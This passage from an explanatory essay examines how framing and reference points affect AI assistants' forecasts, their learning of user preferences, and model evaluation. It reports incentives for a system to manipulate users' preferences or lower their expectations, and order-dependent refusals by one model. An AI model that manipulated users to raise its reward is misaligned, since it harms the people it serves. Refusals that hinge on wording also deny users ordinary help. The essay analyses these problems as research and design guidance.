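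This theoretical case for silence suits a hospital better than a consumer assistant. It assumes that the person has useful knowledge of their own, shares the designer's goals and interprets silence correctly. Someone who asks an assistant about the odds usually has less knowledge to rely on than a doctor who has examined the patient, and may reasonably object if the assistant hides an estimate. A better compromise is to give the forecast and add a recommendation only if the user asks for one. McLaughlin and Spiess's model also supports this, since a recommendation adds no information for someone who already has the score it was based on.

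### Experiments with AI predictions

A recent experiment seems to show a large effect of this kind. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. Since nothing they did could now change the contents, taking both boxes always paid $1 more. (This is a version of a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's problem.)

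Although the AI made no real predictions, 41% of participants in the first study gave up the guaranteed dollar when it had supposedly filled the box, compared with 26% when a random device had. In a larger second study, the shares were 42% to 45% with the AI and 15% with the random device. Across both studies, the AI raised the odds of giving up the dollar by a factor of 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70), which doesn't mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up.

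The experiment doesn't isolate a reference-point effect, because participants didn't see the prediction before choosing and so had no forecast to compare outcomes with. The prediction also determined the payoff. Someone who thinks the AI is usually right can treat taking Box B alone as a sign that it contains $3. By that reasoning, giving up the dollar yields more money on average if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Naito and Shirado attribute the result to this kind of reasoning rather than to changed preferences. But belief in the AI's accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because participants estimated it at about 62% on average, below that threshold, and those who gave up the dollar gave much the same estimates as those who didn't.

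Predictions from human experts also had this effect. In hypothetical choices about jobs and phone plans, participants gave up the sure benefit in 27% of answers after an AI prediction and 37% after a human expert's, compared with 11% when nobody had made a prediction.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study in which 121 people decided on loan applications with an AI's advice. One group also saw the predicted profit or loss. When the AI predicted a loss, that group followed its advice 81% of the time, compared with 71% for people who saw only the advice. The difference was not statistically significant. It fits loss aversion, but a predicted loss is also a good reason to refuse a loan even for someone who isn't loss-averse.

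### Waiting times, house prices and pay

Some of the best field evidence that forecasts act as reference points comes from waiting times. Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022), in *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, used machine learning to predict waits at an urban hospital. Some patients received the median prediction, which about half of waits should exceed. Others received the 70th or 90th percentile, which about 30% or 10% of waits should exceed. The median made no difference to satisfaction, while both longer estimates improved it, the 70th percentile most. Loss aversion around the announced wait, combined with some displeasure at hearing a long estimate, would produce this pattern. But these results concern satisfaction rather than choices, and patients who expect a long wait may also plan for it better.

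Callers to service lines behave similarly. According to *Linking Delay Announcements, Abandonment, and Service Time*, each minute of waiting past the announced delay raises the rate at which callers hang up by as much as 52%. They may feel the extra wait as a loss, or may have stopped believing the announcement. *The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements*, a study of two call centres at an Israeli bank, found loss aversion over waits of at least 90 seconds, though the researchers had to infer callers' reference points from a model.

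Algorithmic estimates can influence transactions as large as house sales. The property website Zillow publishes an automatic valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million American homes. *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) used sudden updates to the algorithm to separate its influence from other causes. A 1% higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%, and a 1% higher estimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081% at a given asking price. For a $400,000 house, an extra $4,000 on the estimate would add about $2,900 to the asking price if it came before listing, or about $320 to the sale price if it came after.

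In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) report a larger effect on the sale price, about $1,500 for every $10,000 added to the estimate. The two results are not directly comparable because Fu and colleagues exclude any effect that works through the asking price.

Neither study can show whether sellers changed their reference point or their beliefs. A seller who sees a higher estimate has reason to think the house is worth more. *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (2024) cites research in which asking prices that differed from the Zestimate were mostly above it. That could mean sellers treat anything below the Zestimate as a loss, but sellers also ask for more than they expect to get because buyers negotiate.

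The estimates also have benefits, which is a reason not to withhold them. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* summarises a study which estimated that they raised buyers' surplus by an average of 5.94% and sellers' profit by 4.36%, mainly by making people less uncertain about what a house was worth.

There is much less evidence about pay, although Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about it, according to OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026). DeRose's *Even AI tools like ChatGPT think your employees should be making more* (2025) describes a survey by the software company Payscale in which nearly one in five employees had turned to a chatbot for salary information. The assistant's figure may be the only one they have, since more than 40% of US job postings gave no pay in September 2024,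 according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work*. Someone who expects $95,000 may see an offer of $90,000 as a loss, while someone who expects $85,000 would see it as a gain.

That makes it worrying if the figure depends on who is asking. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) describes a test in which five language models suggested lower targets for women than for men with the same qualifications. The test did not measure what job seekers did with the models' answers. *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) provides the nearest field evidence, from two experiments with more than 3,100 job seekers in the US technology sector. A little encouragement led more of them to negotiate and increased their pay gains, but the encouragement was neither AI advice nor a pay forecast.

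No published field experiment seems to vary the salary figure an AI gives and then track what pay people ask for and accept. Such an experiment should also ask participants what they think employers would pay. If two groups give the same answers but accept different offers, a change in reference point becomes the more likely explanation.

### Presenting a forecast

Any useful forecast from an assistant influences expectations, but the assistant can avoid some unnecessary effects. The table uses the example of someone about to sell a house.

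| Part of the forecast | What the assistant might say | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "My central estimate is $400,000, with an 80% chance of a price between $370,000 and $435,000." | A wide range gives less help with the asking price, and the seller may fix on the top of it |
| Timing | "Do you have a price in mind? I'll give you my estimate either way." | The conversation takes longer, and the seller may cling to their own first figure |
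| Base rate | "Of 20 similar houses that sold nearby this year, half went for less than $395,000." | The comparison may not fit this house, and the assistant could favour an outcome by choosing which houses to include |
| Revision | "In March I estimated $400,000. Two recent sales nearby have brought that down to $385,000." | Repeating the old figure keeps it available as a reference point |

When the assistant gives a range, it should state the probability that the outcome will fall inside it, and the designer should check that outcomes do so as often as the assistant claims. Malik and Manzoor found that people's reliance on the Zestimate varied with the width of the range beside it, so too narrow a range could mislead people about how much to trust the estimate. The assistant should not apply the lesson of the hospital experiment when the user has a decision to make. A deliberately low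 forecast might leave a seller pleasantly surprised, but it could also persuade them to accept a poor offer. If the assistant gives a cautious figure, it should say what the figure means, for example "seven in ten patients wait less than 50 minutes".

McLaughlin and Spiess cite two studies in which people followed an algorithm's recommendation more closely when they saw it at the start than when they saw it after making a provisional judgement. This is a reason to let users think first when they know something relevant, but not to delay bad news. Reference points adjust slowly, so someone who hears early that a bonus is unlikely has longer to get used to it. However, early forecasts are often less accurate and need more revisions.

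When an assistant gives base rates, it should report how people's choices turned out rather than how many people made each choice. The share of similar investors who lost money helps the user judge the risk, while the share who took the gamble mostly affects what the user expects to do. The savings calculation shows that this expectation can be enough to change the choice. If the user asks what others chose, the assistant should answer and add how those choices turned out, if it knows.

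Revising a forecast matters most when the news is bad. *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2017) examines bidders who were winning an online auction and then lost. Each extra day in the lead made bidders who lost abruptly 6 percentage points more likely to leave the marketplace. Time in the lead had no such effect on bidders who had already seen higher competing bids. These data are observational and come from auctions, but they suggest that an assistant should pass on a worse forecast when it gets one rather than wait for the final result.

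The assistant should also keep a record of its original forecast. Zillow occasionally recalculates its past estimates when it improves its data or algorithm, so its history chart may not show the figure a homeowner saw at the time. The new figure may be more accurate, but the homeowner may still be counting on the old one.

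## Learning preferences from choices the assistant has framed

The comparisons and expectations an assistant gives its users also affect what it learns about them. An assistant may record a user's choices to personalize later answers. If it treats those choices as evidence of fixed preferences, it will mistake the effect of its own wording for a fact about the user.

### How a frame becomes a preference

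Suppose the assistant assumes that people follow expected utility theory with constant relative risk aversion. In this common model, a final balance of w is worth:

- u(w) = w^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

A higher coefficient γ means more caution, and someone with a γ of 0 cares only about the average result. Someone with a γ of about 2.2 would find the two options in the savings case equally good, so the assistant infers a γ above 2.2 from a safe choice and below 2.2 from a gamble. But a person with a linear value function and λ = 2 takes the safe option when the assistant counts from $50,000 and gambles when it counts from $60,000. No single γ fits both choices, and the estimate depends on which framing the assistant used first.

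The dividing line also depends on what the assistant counts as wealth. If the user has another $400,000 elsewhere and the assistant counts it, the line rises from 2.2 to about 19.

The error can then reinforce itself. Suppose that, in the assistant's model, cautious users take the safe option 80% of the time, bold users take it 20% of the time, and a new user is equally likely to be either. The assistant measures outcomes from the user's current balance of $50,000, the user takes the safe option, and the probability that the user is cautious rises to 80%. The assistant then uses the current balance again next time, because that frame suits a cautious user. After three safe choices, the probability reaches 98%. If the assistant had measured from $60,000 each time, three gambles by the same person would have raised the probability that they were bold to 98%.

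*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalization targets the preferences currently inferred for a user. When those preferences are inferred from choices the assistant has framed, the assistant has partly created its own target. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objectives end up in its users' preferences after long interaction.

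AI-written text can shift choices enough to affect what a system learns from them. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a study of 529 people, plain statements about sustainability had no significant effect on choices, but framing the same content more than doubled the odds that people chose a sustainable item. If 30% would have chosen one without the framing, about 51% would choose one with it. A system that logged the choices but not the framing would infer that these users cared more about the environment.

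Similar errors can arise before an assistant has any users. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these judgements are not stable preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that majority verdicts can depend on answers people might not repeat, although inconsistency has causes other than wording and the remaining raters aren't necessarily right.

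### A model of choice that includes the frame

A better learner would treat the frame as one of the causes of the choice. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) writes prospect theory's value function with the reference point as an explicit variable, and the same approach gives a likelihood for the savings case:

- P(safe | f) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × [V(safe, r) − V(gamble, r)]))

Here f is the frame and r is the reference point the person uses after reading it. V is an option's average value measured from r, and k is how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher value. If k is 0, they choose at random.

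Suppose the value function is linear and everyone adopts the frame's reference point. The logarithm of the odds of a safe choice is then:

- −k from $46,000
- k(2λ − 3) from $50,000
- −kλ from $60,000

If the assistant assigns these frames at random and 38%, 62% and 27% of people choose the safe option, the first share gives a k of about 0.5. Dividing the third expression by the first gives a λ of about 2. The second share then tests the model, which correctly predicts 62%. But the estimates are imprecise. With 1,000 people per group, the 95% interval for λ from the first and third shares alone is roughly 1.4 to 2.6.

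A good fit doesn't prove the model is right. The same three shares would occur if everyone had a λ of about 2.3 and a k of 0.48, and a fifth of people ignored the wording and measured gains and losses from a goal of $58,400. The assistant couldn't tell from these data whether some of its users had a goal that mattered to them.

| Quantity | Can randomized frames identify it? |
|---|---|
| The share choosing the safe option under each frame, and the framing gap | Yes, without a model of how people choose |
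| λ and k | Only if the form of the model is right |
| How many people keep their own reference point, and what it is | Not from one pair of options, though varying the amounts helps |
| One user's λ or reference point | Not from a single choice |
| Whether loss aversion is a preference or a mistake | No |

Without randomization, even the first row fails, because the groups may differ from the start. People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for modelling imperfect people assume that their behaviour stays fixed. Such a method could misestimate the preferences of a user who gambles more often after coming to understand the odds.

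*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) shows what can be learned from choices when a frame promotes an option, such as with a "recommended" label. In its model, an option x is worth u(x) without the label and u(x) + v(x) with it, where v(x) is never negative. In a version with random choice, the options' relative weights can be estimated from choices made with no labels and with every possible set of one or two options labelled.

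Data can also show that the model is wrong. Suppose 70% of people choose product a when nothing has a label, 45% when only b or only c has one, and 10% when both do. The model rules out this pattern, although it looks like ordinary susceptibility to labels. Labelling b draws 25% of people away from a, and so does labelling c, so labelling both can draw away at most 50%, leaving a with at least 20%. The model suits labels better than reference points, since counting from $60,000 changes the value of both savings options.

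### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant could predict what a user would do in every situation and under every frame and still be unable to deduce what the user wants. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and mistake. Observed behaviour results from both together, and any reward function could produce it when paired with some planner.

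The person who takes the safe option from $50,000 and gambles from $60,000 has several possible explanations.

| What the person wants | How they decide |
|---|---|
| The most money on average | Correctly from $60,000, but with too much fear of loss from $50,000 |
| Security | Correctly from $50,000, but the $60,000 maximum tempts them into a mistake |
| To avoid falling short of whatever figure they have just read | Correctly both times |
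| The opposite of any of these | By always doing what serves their wants worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the absurd one in the last row. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. One of the shortest explanations is that whatever people do is exactly what they want.

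They also argue, without proof, that any explanation most people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's preferences would have to include the size of each effect.

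Observing the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem, so the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Each one gives a different kind of answer:

- If errors are random, the option people choose more often is the one they prefer. But a learner that mostly uses the $60,000 frame will then count a systematic effect of that frame as a preference for gambling.
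- If wording should never matter, one of the two choices is a mistake, but the assumption doesn't identify which.
- If people who choose the same way under every frame want what they choose, as Goldin and Reck assume, the learner can estimate the preferences of consistent choosers.
- If people's stated aims are accurate, the learner can ask for them and use them to interpret the choice.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a result by van der Laan and colleagues that rewards can be identified exactly if the analyst already knows one way of behaving that would earn zero reward on average in every situation, but nobody knows this about a user's savings decisions.

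The theorem is therefore less discouraging than it sounds, since people often infer what others want by sharing assumptions of this kind. It does mean that any designer who claims to have learned users' true preferences from their behaviour has also judged which behaviour was mistaken, and the designer should write that judgement down.

### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), a robotics paper, is the most direct attempt to put prospect theory into a machine's model of people. It compares a model based on prospect theory with the usual "noisily rational" model, in which people are always most likely to choose the action with the highest average reward. In one study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Most said they would stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning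 red and accelerating was better on average. The noisily rational model can't predict this, because it never gives the option with the lower average reward more than a 50% chance.

In another study, ten people stacked cups with a robot arm in a laboratory. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, and an unstable one earned 105 points but fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot modelled them as noisily rational, it predicted that they would build the unstable tower and kept reaching for the cup they wanted. When it modelled them using prospect theory, they finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

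The laboratory result is encouraging, but it comes from only ten people. The comparisons of fit are weaker evidence because the prospect-theory model has six parameters and the other model has one. In the online cup study, the researchers also scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model could overfit when data are scarce.

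The cup study also shows why correctly predicting a choice doesn't necessarily identify its cause. No outcome was below zero, so loss aversion had no effect. Without probability weighting, any value-function exponent below about 0.97 is enough to make the stable tower more attractive.

The robots' model treats rewards above zero as gains and rewards below zero as losses. An engineer who used it for the savings case would have to decide what zero means. If the rewards are final balances, nothing is a loss, but if they are changes from $50,000, the gamble could end in a $4,000 loss. That decision sets a reference point before the system has observed anyone. Li and Zhao avoid a fixed zero by offering four ways to estimate the price a shopper expects, but they say that choosing an appropriate reference point remains a challenge. Their model is also meant to help sellers design bundles, and sellers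 influence the prices that shoppers expect.

Some researchers have tried the reverse, changing how people answer to suit the learner's model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the points system of a delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. Under one model, people prefer the route that has collected more points. Under another, they prefer the route with fewer departures from the best possible play. Displaying either measure beside the routes, or training people to use it, moved their answers towards the matching model. Changing only the question had smaller and less consistent effects.

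In most of these comparisons, the system learned the points more accurately as a result. But when people were trained to count points collected, their answers fitted that model better and the system still learned comparatively poor rewards from them. The researchers could tell because they had set the true rewards. An assistant that words its questions to get tidier answers about savings has no known true preferences to compare with what it learns.

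### When a system gains by changing the user

An assistant can learn the wrong preference by accident, but some training objectives also reward it for changing the preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change, including through the system's actions. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. If it maximizes its total points, with each step scored by what Bob wants at the time, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

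Reference points create the same incentive, because an assistant rewarded for satisfaction would gain by making people expect less. In the savings case, a person with λ = 2 values their choice at 2 when they measure from $50,000 and at 7 when they measure from $46,000. Below $46,000, lowering the reference point by another $1,000 raises the value by 1, though the money stays the same. If a gloomy introduction reduces satisfaction by 12 units once, and its effect on the reference point lasts, the gain of 5 units per decision exceeds that loss by the third such decision.

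Shorter planning horizons are only a partial remedy. They rule out slow forms of influence and remove the incentive for others, but they also keep the system from accounting for long-term harms. Clickbait, for example, increases engagement today and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can cause unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The table applies five of them to savings.

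| What the system tries to satisfy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | It lowers the user's expectations |
| The user's preferences at the end | It persuades the user afterwards that a bad result was fine |
| The user's initial preferences | It holds the user to a hope of $60,000 that they have since given up |
| The preferences the user would have developed without it | It ignores what the user has learned from it about risk |
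| Every preference the user could come to have, compared with doing nothing | It would replace $52,000 with a certain $54,000, but would never move the user from the safe option to the gamble |

Periodic retraining may not correct the third problem, because a user whom the system has kept in one state may sincerely ask to stay there. The last objective resembles Bernheim and Rangel's ranking and has the same weakness of leaving most close choices undecided.

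These examples prove that the incentives can exist, but they don't show that current assistants act on them. A system also has to learn during training that influencing users increases its reward. Some influence is welcome, since a user who stops counting on an unrealistic $60,000 may be better off. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical influence can seem good or bad depending on the story attached to it, so the designer still has to decide which influence is acceptable.

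### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to log the frame with each choice, as in the decision records described earlier. This makes other corrections possible, but it doesn't remove any bias and it requires the company to store more of its users' financial conversations.

A designer can measure a frame's effect by randomizing the frame in a small share of conversations. Detecting the 15-point gap from the earlier example takes about 340 people. If the assistant randomizes 5% of suitable conversations, that requires about 6,800 suitable conversations, each with a different user. Some users will get a less convenient description, so every version should be complete and accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar checks for training data, using equivalent questions with different wording and answers in random order. They would still keep some unstable answers, because a person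 who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning.

Excluding framed choices from training can bias the estimate of users' preferences. Every description has some frame, so the designer can exclude only the more strongly framed choices. Suppose the designer drops every conversation in which the assistant described outcomes relative to the user's goal. If 40% of users have goals, and 70% of them gamble compared with 40% of the rest, then 52% of all users gamble. The designer would estimate 40% from the remaining data, because the exclusion also removes the users who have goals.

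A designer can also break the loop by preventing the assistant from using its learned estimate of a user's caution to choose a frame. The assistant could still use the estimate to decide which products to mention, and give everyone the same default description of each product. This gives up some personalization, but two users who start with different frames would no longer drift further apart because of those frames.

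*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift users' preferences compared with a baseline policy, both in one step and in total. For example, a designer could compare how often users choose the safe option after using the assistant and after reading plain balances, and allow a difference of at most 5 percentage points. However, the baseline would also frame the choice, and an assistant could reach the cap just by correcting a widespread misunderstanding of risk.

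## Testing whether the model is swayed by frames

An assistant can be influenced by frames as well as create them. A user who asks about a treatment with a 60% chance of working may get a yes, while a user who asks about the same treatment with a 40% chance of not working gets a warning. A designer can check for this by asking the model the same question in different frames. (Frames that the model adds to its own answers need a separate check.)

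### How to run the test

For the savings case, the designer would ask the model which option it advises and follow these steps:

1. Write two prompts with the same facts and different frames. One could measure both options from the guaranteed $46,000 and the other from the $60,000 maximum.
2. Make a second version of each prompt with the options in the opposite order. Otherwise, a model that favours whichever option comes first could seem to favour safety.
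3. Send every prompt many times, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
4. Sort the answers into fixed categories, such as "safe option", "gamble", "uncertain" and "refused".
5. Count how often the category changes between frames. Separately, count how often the advice reverses from one option to the other.
6. Count how often two answers to an identical prompt differ, and use that as the baseline.

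The baseline matters because models often give different answers to the same prompt. A model that picked between two options at random would give different advice in half of all pairs, even if the frame had no effect.

For a forced choice between two options, subtracting the baseline doesn't give the size of the effect. If the model picks the safe option with probability p₁ under one frame and p₂ under the other, then:

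- disagreement between frames − average disagreement within frames = (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a model chooses an option 80% of the time under one frame and 50% of the time under the other. Two answers from different frames will then differ 50% of the time, and two answers from the same frame will differ 41% of the time on average. These rates are only 9 points apart, although the framing gap is 30 points. The designer should therefore report the framing gap for forced choices and keep the comparison with the same-frame baseline for open advice.

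Repeating one scenario makes the result for that scenario more precise, but other scenarios may give different results. Even rewording a scenario within the same frame can change the result. When Chandramouli and Gernand tested paraphrases, the framing gap differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A test designer therefore needs many scenarios and several wordings of each.

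### Changed advice and reversed advice

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on open advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal problems, and gave each four different chances of success. They worded each of these as a gain, as a loss and neutrally, for a total of 2,880 prompts. In one scenario, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

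The advice changed category between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases, but it reversed between yes and no in only 0.63%. In 92% of the changes, the loss version moved the advice from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". A test that counted only reversals would have missed almost all of these changes, even though a user who reads "no" may well decide differently from one who reads "uncertain".

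GPT-4o-mini changed its advice most often, in 63% of cases, while the other six models ranged from 22% to 33%. The loss version also raised the models' ratings of how risky the action was, on a scale from 1 to 5, by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but by only 0.11 when it was 80%.

Random variation explains little of the effect. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Answers differed in 7.1% of comparisons between runs of the same prompt, and in 34.3% of comparisons between different frames.

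Not every change in the model's answer is a mistake. The prompts give the probability of success but usually not how much the user would gain or lose, so "uncertain" is often a reasonable answer. A user who writes that a plan has a 40% chance of not working may be expressing doubts, which a good human adviser would notice, but may just as easily have copied the figure from a leaflet. If the advice depends on the user's doubts, the assistant should ask about them rather than infer them from the wording.

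### Stating both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also tested two remedies. In probability canonicalization, the system rewrites either version as one standard sentence with both figures, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of no success. This cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%. The other remedy, telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the user's phrasing, only reduced the rate to 22.8%.

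Part of canonicalization's success is guaranteed, because the system rewrites the gain and loss prompts into the same prompt. The remaining 6.7% is therefore just the rate at which the models give different answers to an identical prompt. The method makes advice more consistent between users but doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording.

That is still useful, because it takes little effort and no retraining. But the standard sentence also has a frame, since it always puts success first, and the experiment doesn't show whether the advice would change if failure came first. A designer who adopts the method should test both orders. They should also check how reliably the system finds and converts the probabilities in users' messages, because a mistake there would misstate the odds.

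The savings case needs a different standard form because its frames differ in their reference points, not in which probability they state. The system could convert every version so that each outcome appears as a final balance along with its change from today, which is also the default that suits human readers.

### Choices between a safe option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand had six models choose between a safe option and a gamble. The four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 machines or 600 hectares at risk. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved either all or none. They wrote gain and loss versions of every scenario, put the options in random order and collected 11,519 choices.

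The models could also read up to four cards with more information about the options. The table gives the framing gap in percentage points for three of the tested limits.

| Model | No cards | Up to two cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

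The gaps were mostly smaller when models could read more, but this doesn't establish that the information made them less sensitive to framing. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so reading them could have made the models more cautious in the loss versions, where they gambled most often, without changing how they responded to the frame. The cards also described outcomes in both gain and loss terms, and the prompts with cards had a different format, either of which could also have affected the gaps.

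GPT-4o-mini's gap nearly doubled when the limit rose from two cards to four, so designers can't rely on extra background, such as web search results, to protect an assistant from framing.

A designer could also measure a frame's effect on a shopping assistant in dollars. Suppose the assistant is as likely to buy a product for $100 when the seller describes it in terms of gains as for $90 when the seller describes it in terms of losses. Switching to the gain wording then has the same effect as a $10 discount, so the seller's wording could cost the user roughly $10.

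### Models that calculate

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, seem much less swayed by framing. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, whatever the order or frame. Order and framing strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

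However, the study didn't measure a framing gap. If p is the share of answers that pick a particular option, its measure of frame consistency is:

- 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

A model scores well if it prefers one option when the payoffs are gains and the other when they are losses. This scoring makes sense if the loss version turns each gain into a loss of the same size, because the option with the higher average gain then has the higher average loss. But the two versions would then describe different outcomes, whereas different frames describe the same outcomes in different ways. Someone who chose the safe option for gains and the gamble for losses, as prospect theory predicts, would get a perfect score, and someone who always chose the safe option would get the lowest score. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning models calculate, but weaker evidence that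 a change of reference point would not affect them.

More recent models also seem to calculate the average payoff. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 tokens. It estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. A model that chose only by average payoff would accept 10 tokens but refuse 9, so its certainty equivalent would be about 9.5. The estimates were 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

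The researchers then changed details that shouldn't matter. For example, they put the gamble first, wrote "5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance", or said that a financial adviser would review the answer. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens, so a larger number means the model was less consistent.

| Model | Same prompt repeated | Different phrasing | Extra sentence | Different order |
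|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.950 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |

The first column is a standard deviation. The other columns give the largest difference between versions, leaving out the most variable fifth of the phrasings and extra sentences. By these figures, Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although one sentence in the paper describes it as more stable than the others.

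None of these changes replaced a gain wording with a loss wording, so the table doesn't directly measure susceptibility to framing. But it fits Mikaelson and colleagues' suggested explanation that a model that calculates the average gets the same result however the question is worded.

A model that is steady with small sums may not be with large ones. When the researchers raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from being risk-neutral to accepting a guaranteed amount about 8% below the average to avoid the gamble. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap rose from about 5% to about 15%. A designer should therefore test the model with sums as large as those users will ask about.

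Refusals can also depend on how a choice is presented. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, Claude refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the safe option came first, a difference that would not show up in a test that dropped refusals.

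### Why the results differ

The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost like a calculator in Ge and colleagues' gambles, but it changed its advice in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. The gambles had stated payoffs, so the model could work out which option had the higher average. Zhang and colleagues' prompts mostly gave only a probability, so the model usually couldn't calculate which option was better. In two of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, the options tie, because a one-in-three chance of saving 600 and a certainty of saving 200 have the same average. Wording can influence the answer more when calculation doesn't favor either option. The test should therefore include ties and questions with missing information, since users' real questions often have no computable answer.

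Whether the model reasons before it answers also matters. Chandramouli and Gernand asked for a single letter and turned off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues found that early GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking first. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4% of cases, but they don't report its reasoning settings, and the figure may be different with more or less reasoning. The designer should run the test with the settings that users will get.

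Newer models are often less swayed by framing, but not always. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, did worst in Zhang and colleagues' test, yet GPT-5 changed its advice slightly more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tests that compared gain and loss versions included no general-purpose OpenAI model later than GPT-5.1 and no Claude model later than Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Studies from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. For example, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found a framing effect in GPT-3 in 2023, but that is weak evidence about models several generations later.

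### An attitude to risk or a familiar text

A model that avoids risk with gains and takes risks with losses seems to share the attitude to risk that prospect theory describes. It could also be repeating answers to famous problems from its training data, such as the disease problem, which appears with its usual results in many textbooks and articles.

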